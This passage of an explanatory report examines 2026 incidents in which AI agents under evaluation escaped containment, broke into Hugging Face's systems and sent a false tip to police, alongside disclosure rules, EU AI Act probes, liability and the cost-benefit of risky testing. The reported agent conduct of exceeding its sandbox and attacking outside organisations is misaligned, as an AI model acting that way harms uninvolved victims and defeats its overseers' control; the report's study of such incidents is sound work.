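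The right would be useless if the evaluator had already deleted its logs, so the contract also has to require the evaluator to keep them. The right also would not directly help outsiders, such as a company whose website an agent attacks, because they are not the evaluator's customers and may never have heard of it.

### Telling the victims and the government

The American agencies advise operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it used only to reach another target. They also advise operators to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own incident responders, meet any legal duty to report and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. Operators can also volunteer information about control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA.

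Victims have sometimes waited a long time to be told. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems about ten days before OpenAI told the company, which by then had found the intrusion itself and contacted the FBI. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after another breach, and that Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

A bill in the US Senate would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The deadline would help when a company knows about an incident and delays reporting it. If the 72 hours start when the company discovers the problem, the deadline would not have shortened the 72 days in which nobody noticed the false tip.

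### The European investigations

The EU's AI Act is the first broad AI law under which AI companies can face large fines. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, document their safety tests and report serious incidents (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). The European Commission can demand information, investigate suspected failures, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

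On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies, which, according to KultureGeek, arrived on 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the two developers have since changed their risk assessments.

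The companies may have a defence. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore argue that models still in testing fall outside the Act. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during a test but do apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to a legal dispute.

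The exemption seems easier to claim for some models than for others. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was already a commercial product, so OpenAI would have more trouble arguing that the model's part in it happened before the model reached the market.

It is also not obvious that the tests took place in "real-world conditions". OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet, and an accidental escape differs from a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. The Commission could avoid this question by focusing on what the companies did beforehand. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

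If the exemption covered everything that happened before release, a company whose most dangerous models did harm could escape the Act's duties because it hadn't released them. But if the Act applied fully to every test, companies might test less before release. The official's position avoids both results by exempting contained tests, but a company then learns only after something has gone wrong that the rules apply.

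### Who pays for the damage

Criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to these cases. The security expert Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the crime depends on knowingly breaking into a system, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

A victim suing for negligence would not have to prove that intention, but would instead argue that the company had failed to take reasonable care. National Law Review predicts that the American agencies' practices will become a benchmark for reasonable care, even though they are voluntary. They would be weaker evidence in a case about the July incidents, because the agencies published them three months later.

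When a developer hires an outside evaluator, their contract can settle which of them pays for losses from a test. If, for example, Irregular had agreed with Anthropic to cover losses from a faulty environment, Anthropic could recover money from it. The real company that shared a name with Irregular's invented one had no part in any such agreement, so it would have to sue or hope that Anthropic or Irregular offered to pay.

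ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, and for details of the attack that others in the industry could study. The $100 million was not an estimate of what the break-in had cost Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report a month after the request. A small business with a poorly secured website would have much less bargaining power than Hugging Face.

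### Whether penalties encourage silence

Making companies pay gives them a reason to prevent accidents, but it may also give them a reason to hide them. Suppose a developer finds an old break-in that the victim has not noticed. If it discloses the incident, it pays a fine F. If it says nothing, there is a chance d that someone finds out, and the company then pays a fine G. On cost alone, disclosure is cheaper only if:

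F < d × G

If d, the chance that a concealed incident is discovered, is 20%, the fine for a concealed incident has to be more than five times the fine for a disclosed one. A regulator that imposed the same fine in both cases would make concealment cheaper. A company could do even better by never searching its records for incidents, so a duty to disclose works best if companies are also required to search.

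Aviation deals with this by protecting only some reports. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation staff in the United States, which has received well over a million reports. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people who promptly report their own unintentional violations, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The volume of reports suggests that people will report mistakes when it is safe, although it does not show how many would have reported anyway. A company facing a large fine may also behave differently from a pilot protecting a licence.

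AI regulators could make a similar distinction. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates ongoing sharing of safety information from formal reports to an authority. Companies could share information about near misses without risking a fine, while a break-in at an outside organisation would still lead to a formal report and possibly a penalty.

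Penalties do not always improve safety, either. Occidental's guilty plea over an earlier death on Piper Alpha brought no lasting improvement.

The prospect of European fines has not so far stopped AI companies from reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about theirs before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI had less to gain from silence, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of willingness to report, since two of the victims in its incidents had noticed nothing. Neither company had yet been through a formal investigation under the AI Act, and the outcome of the first one may affect how thoroughly other developers search their own records.

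## Whether the risks of testing are a reason to test less

An organisation could avoid test accidents, and any fines for them, by testing less, but it would also lose the warnings tests give. Occasionally a test that destroys something also exposes a danger worth finding.

### The Crew Dragon explosion

In April 2019, SpaceX mounted a Crew Dragon capsule on a test stand at Cape Canaveral, Florida. NASA was paying the company to develop the capsule to carry astronauts, and this one had flown to the International Space Station and back the previous month with nobody aboard. Engineers wanted to fire its small steering thrusters and then its eight SuperDraco engines, which push the capsule away from a failing rocket.

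The thrusters worked, but the capsule exploded about a tenth of a second before the SuperDracos were due to ignite. NASA reported no injuries. SpaceX had cleared the area, and the wind carried the toxic vapour out to sea, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX points to leaky valve as culprit in Crew Dragon test accident*.

SpaceX's statement, reprinted in SatNews (2019), traced the explosion to a leak of liquid nitrogen tetroxide, which makes the fuel burn, into tubes meant for helium gas. Perhaps a cupful leaked. When the escape system pressurised, the helium slammed the liquid into a titanium valve, which broke and caught fire. Spacecraft builders had used titanium safely for decades. In *Returning Human Spaceflight to the United States*, SpaceX's president, Shotwell (2020), explained that the escape system worked at much higher pressures than earlier ones, but that engineers had believed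 the difference did not matter.

SpaceX replaced four of the valves with discs that seal the pipe completely until high pressure bursts them. Astronauts first flew in the capsule in May 2020, at least eight months later than planned, although the parachutes also needed work. According to Business Insider's *A NASA official says the explosion of SpaceX's ship during a test*, Kathy Lueders, who managed the programme at NASA, called the explosion "a gift" because investigators could recover the hardware from the ground and examine it.

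Lueders seems to have been right, though officials had an obvious interest in describing the loss this way. SpaceX's next planned test of the engines was in flight, also without a crew. Investigators would probably have had less to examine if the valve had failed then, and if it had held, the fault could have gone unnoticed until astronauts needed to escape from a failing rocket. The ground test destroyed a capsule and caused some delay, but it hurt nobody because, unlike in the Apollo 1 rehearsal, nobody was inside.

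### Weighing a test

Suppose a new product has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and releasing it with the flaw would do 100 units of harm. A test finds the flaw 70% of the time, and the company then fixes it. The test also has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does 50 units of harm.

Without the test, the expected harm is 10% of 100, or 10 units. The test prevents 70% of this, a gain of 7, and its accidents cost 2% of 50, or 1. The net benefit is therefore 6 units. In general it is:

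B = psL − qD

Here p is the chance of a flaw, s is the chance that the test finds it, and L is the harm from releasing it. The chance of a test accident is q, and the harm from the accident is D. For each variable, the table gives the value at which the test would start to do more harm than good if the others stayed the same.

| | In the example | Net harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw (p) | 10% | below 1.4% |
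| Chance that the test finds it (s) | 70% | below 10% |
| Harm from releasing it (L) | 100 | below 14 |
| Chance of a test accident (q) | 2% | above 14% |
| Harm from the accident (D) | 50 | above 350 |

The test in this example has a lot of room for error. Some tests have much less, especially when the harm from one accident could spread far beyond the test site. This is why estimates of the risk from bird-flu experiments caused such a dispute.

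The formula leaves out what people do after a product passes. In the example, the test misses 30% of flaws, which leaves 3 units of expected harm. If a pass leads the company to release the product m times as widely as it would have without testing, and the harm grows in proportion, the expected harm becomes 3m. The extra harm of 3(m − 1) cancels the net benefit of 6 when m is 3.

A company can reasonably release a product somewhat more widely after it passes a test. If the test never raises a false alarm, a pass cuts the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 3.2%. The company could then release the product to three times as many people with no more expected harm than if it had not tested.

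The danger comes from overrating the test. If the company believes the test finds 95% of flaws, it expects only half a unit of harm from the rest. It might then release the product 18 times as widely and still expect no more than the original 10 units of harm, when the true figure would be 55.

### The Cutter polio vaccine

In 1955 American health officials put too much trust in the safety tests for Jonas Salk's new polio vaccine. Manufacturers treated poliovirus with formaldehyde to make it unable to infect anyone, then tested the vaccine for surviving virus.

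The officials were much more cautious during the field trial in 1954, according to the US Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). The manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory all had to test the vaccine before any child received it. Two of the first six lots failed the government's tests and two more failed the manufacturers', so the organisers postponed the trial by four weeks to do more checks. They also used vaccine from only two companies, and Cutter Laboratories in California was not one of them.

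The trial's success, announced on 12 April 1955, led the government to license six companies, including Cutter, to make the polio vaccine. Officials released most lots after reading the manufacturers' records. The government laboratory had finished its own cell-culture tests for live virus on only about half the lots, and its monkey tests on only six lots. The records covered only lots that the companies wanted to sell, so officials could not see how many the companies had thrown away. From that number, they would have learned that the formaldehyde quite often left live virus behind.

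Children given Cutter's vaccine began to fall ill within two weeks, and on 27 April the government asked Cutter to recall it. By late May, 17 in every 100,000 people who had received it had developed polio, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 of those given other manufacturers' vaccines. Time's *Cutter Verdict* reports that six of Cutter's 17 lots caused an abnormal number of cases. *Facility-Associated Release of Polioviruses into Communities* (Bandyopadhyay, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that 51 vaccinated children and 113 of their contacts were paralysed in total. Ten of these people died.

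A test can easily miss a small amount of live virus. Suppose one dose in a thousand is infectious and a laboratory checks 500 doses. The chance that it finds nothing is 0.999^500, or 61%. If a lot of 100,000 doses passes this test and is used, about 100 children receive live virus.

Whether the tests contributed to the outbreak depends on what officials would have done without them. Officials are very unlikely to have given 400,000 children an untested vaccine, so the passing results probably helped cause the outbreak. But if officials had gone ahead without testing, children would also have received the lots that manufacturers discarded because of the tests.

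The Public Health Service responded by improving the tests. It required more uniform samples and additional checks at two critical points in production, and sent scientists to visit the factories. It saw little value in having a government laboratory repeat the manufacturers' tests. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of a book by the vaccine researcher Paul Offit, Treanor (2006) adds that the manufacturers did not fully understand the process they used to inactivate the virus. Better tests could catch more of the resulting mistakes, but a more reliable process would have prevented them.

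### What a passed AI evaluation is worth

Vaccine testers know what to look for, but an AI evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a set of tests in which GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, exploited only 5% of instances of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt.

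AI evaluators therefore can't reliably estimate s, the chance that their test finds a flaw, so a developer doesn't know how much extra freedom a pass justifies. Barnett and Thiergart still consider evaluations valuable, but don't think they should be the main way of making AI safe.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make a broader case against safety measures. They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling, so refusing would be kinder.

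Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. AI is likely to be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt safety measures than if they do not.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

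If all four are true, people should not adopt the measures. Cappelen and colleagues exempt precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't help the instruments become more dangerous.

A simple model shows how much depends on what happens after the first failure. Suppose AI development lasts ten years, with at most one failure a year. A failure in the first year does 1.2 units of damage, and the damage a failure would do grows by 20% each year.

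| Chance of failure each year | Chance of any failure in ten years | Expected damage if the first failure ends development | Expected damage if development continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 1.5 | 15.6 |
| 25% | 94% | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 65% | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 40% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the first failure ends development, halving the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 25% increases the expected damage, as the argument implies. Safety measures reduce the expected damage only if they lower that chance to about 7% or less. If development continues after each failure, any reduction in the chance of failure reduces the expected damage.

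Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who doubt that failure is certain because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that doing damage takes much less precision than preventing it. They add that even if safety and danger were evenly matched, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

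Others would accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think that limiting the damage also becomes harder as AI grows more powerful, and that trying to do so may delay a failure until a more dangerous time. But they allow that some measures can both help prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

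The "holists" object to judging a measure by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this objection well with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack will then be larger. They reply that with AI, an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, and they admit that the balance is complicated. This reply seems to be the weakest point of their argument. In the model, it works only if an early failure ends the danger or greatly reduces it, and 10,000 deaths would be a terrible loss to accept for a warning that people might ignore.

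Online commenters on the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raised two other objections. One suspected that the paper assumed its conclusion, which seems unfair, since critics can dispute each premise separately. Another pointed out that many people worried about AI mainly want to pause its development. The third premise does not apply to a pause, because a pause does not let AI become more powerful before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

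Two of the three philosophers, Cappelen and Hawthorne, later wrote a related paper with Simon Goldstein. *AI Survival Stories* describes four ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that they fail to show that such AI would come into destructive conflict with people. If Svarc is right, a certain failure is also less plausible, although people could still cause one by misusing AI.

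The later paper also suggests using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne told critics that their proposal does not support causing or allowing accidents, though it might seem to make test accidents welcome.

The climber story does not fit testing very well. Chalk delays a fall, while a good test makes a weak system fail early, when less depends on it. The Crew Dragon test, for example, was done under conditions where a failure would do limited harm. The argument does apply if passing a test persuades developers to build something more powerful or release the system more widely, but it is then a version of the worry about false assurance.

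### What the 2026 incidents count against

Most of the AI incidents in 2026 happened while evaluators were measuring what models could do without safeguards, not checking whether a finished product was safe. AISI stresses that customers cannot buy the models in the form it tested. The incidents are therefore weak evidence against testing products with their safeguards on.

They do count against the way evaluators ran the other tests, but without the results of those tests, developers would have to guess which safeguards a product needs. The distinction also does not cover every case, since the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test unrelated to hacking.

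Many of the errors would have been easy to prevent, which is another argument for repairing tests rather than cancelling them. However, OpenAI, Irregular and AISI all made serious mistakes within a few months of one another, despite their expertise, so estimates of q should reflect the mistakes that real testers make. If the company in the earlier example thinks its test has a 2% chance of an accident and the true figure is 15%, the test does net harm.

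Defenders of testing can also argue that untested systems would fail among the public instead. AISI describes its purpose as finding dangerous behaviour before developers deploy a model widely. The argument is strong when a developer plans to release the model, because a model that attacks strangers to complete a test might also harm strangers while working for a customer, with fewer experts watching.

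The case for testing is weaker when an untested model would stay in the laboratory. OpenAI never planned to release its research model, so cancelling the evaluation would not have exposed customers to it. The test could still have taught OpenAI something about later models, but only that benefit could justify the risk.

### When to postpone, shrink or replace a test

A test is worth a risk only if its result could change what somebody does. If the company in the example would release its product even after a failed test, or has already decided never to release it, the test prevents no harm, but its accidents still cause 1 unit of harm on average. Such a test should not go ahead unless it has some other use, such as improving a later product.

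Replacing a dangerous test makes sense if a safer one finds nearly as many flaws. Suppose the original test finds 70% of flaws and has a 2% chance of causing an accident. An offline version that cuts that chance to 0.1% is better as long as it finds more than 60.5% of flaws.

Shrinking a test works because each additional run prevents less harm than the one before. Suppose the original test consists of ten independent runs, each with an 11.3% chance of finding the flaw and a 0.2% chance of an accident. On average, the first run prevents about 1.1 units of harm and the tenth about 0.4, while each run causes 0.1 units through accidents. From the 22nd run onwards, each does more harm than good. The formulas for how often to test a standby generator are based on the same reasoning. An evaluator can start with a few runs, read the records, and add more runs only if they are likely to reveal something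 new.

Postponing a test is best when safer conditions are expected and nobody is using the untested system in the meantime. Crew Dragon could wait on the ground while engineers replaced its valves, and OpenAI could hold back a new model while it strengthened its sandboxes. Postponement also makes sense after an unexplained warning, like the ones OpenAI had before it resumed its evaluations on 7 July.

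If people are already using the system, delaying a test leaves them exposed to flaws it might catch. Suppose the flaw in the example would do its 100 units of harm evenly over a year. The test then prevents 7 units a year, or about 0.13 a week. If better equipment would cut the expected harm from accidents from 1 unit to 0.1, it is worth waiting up to about seven weeks for it.
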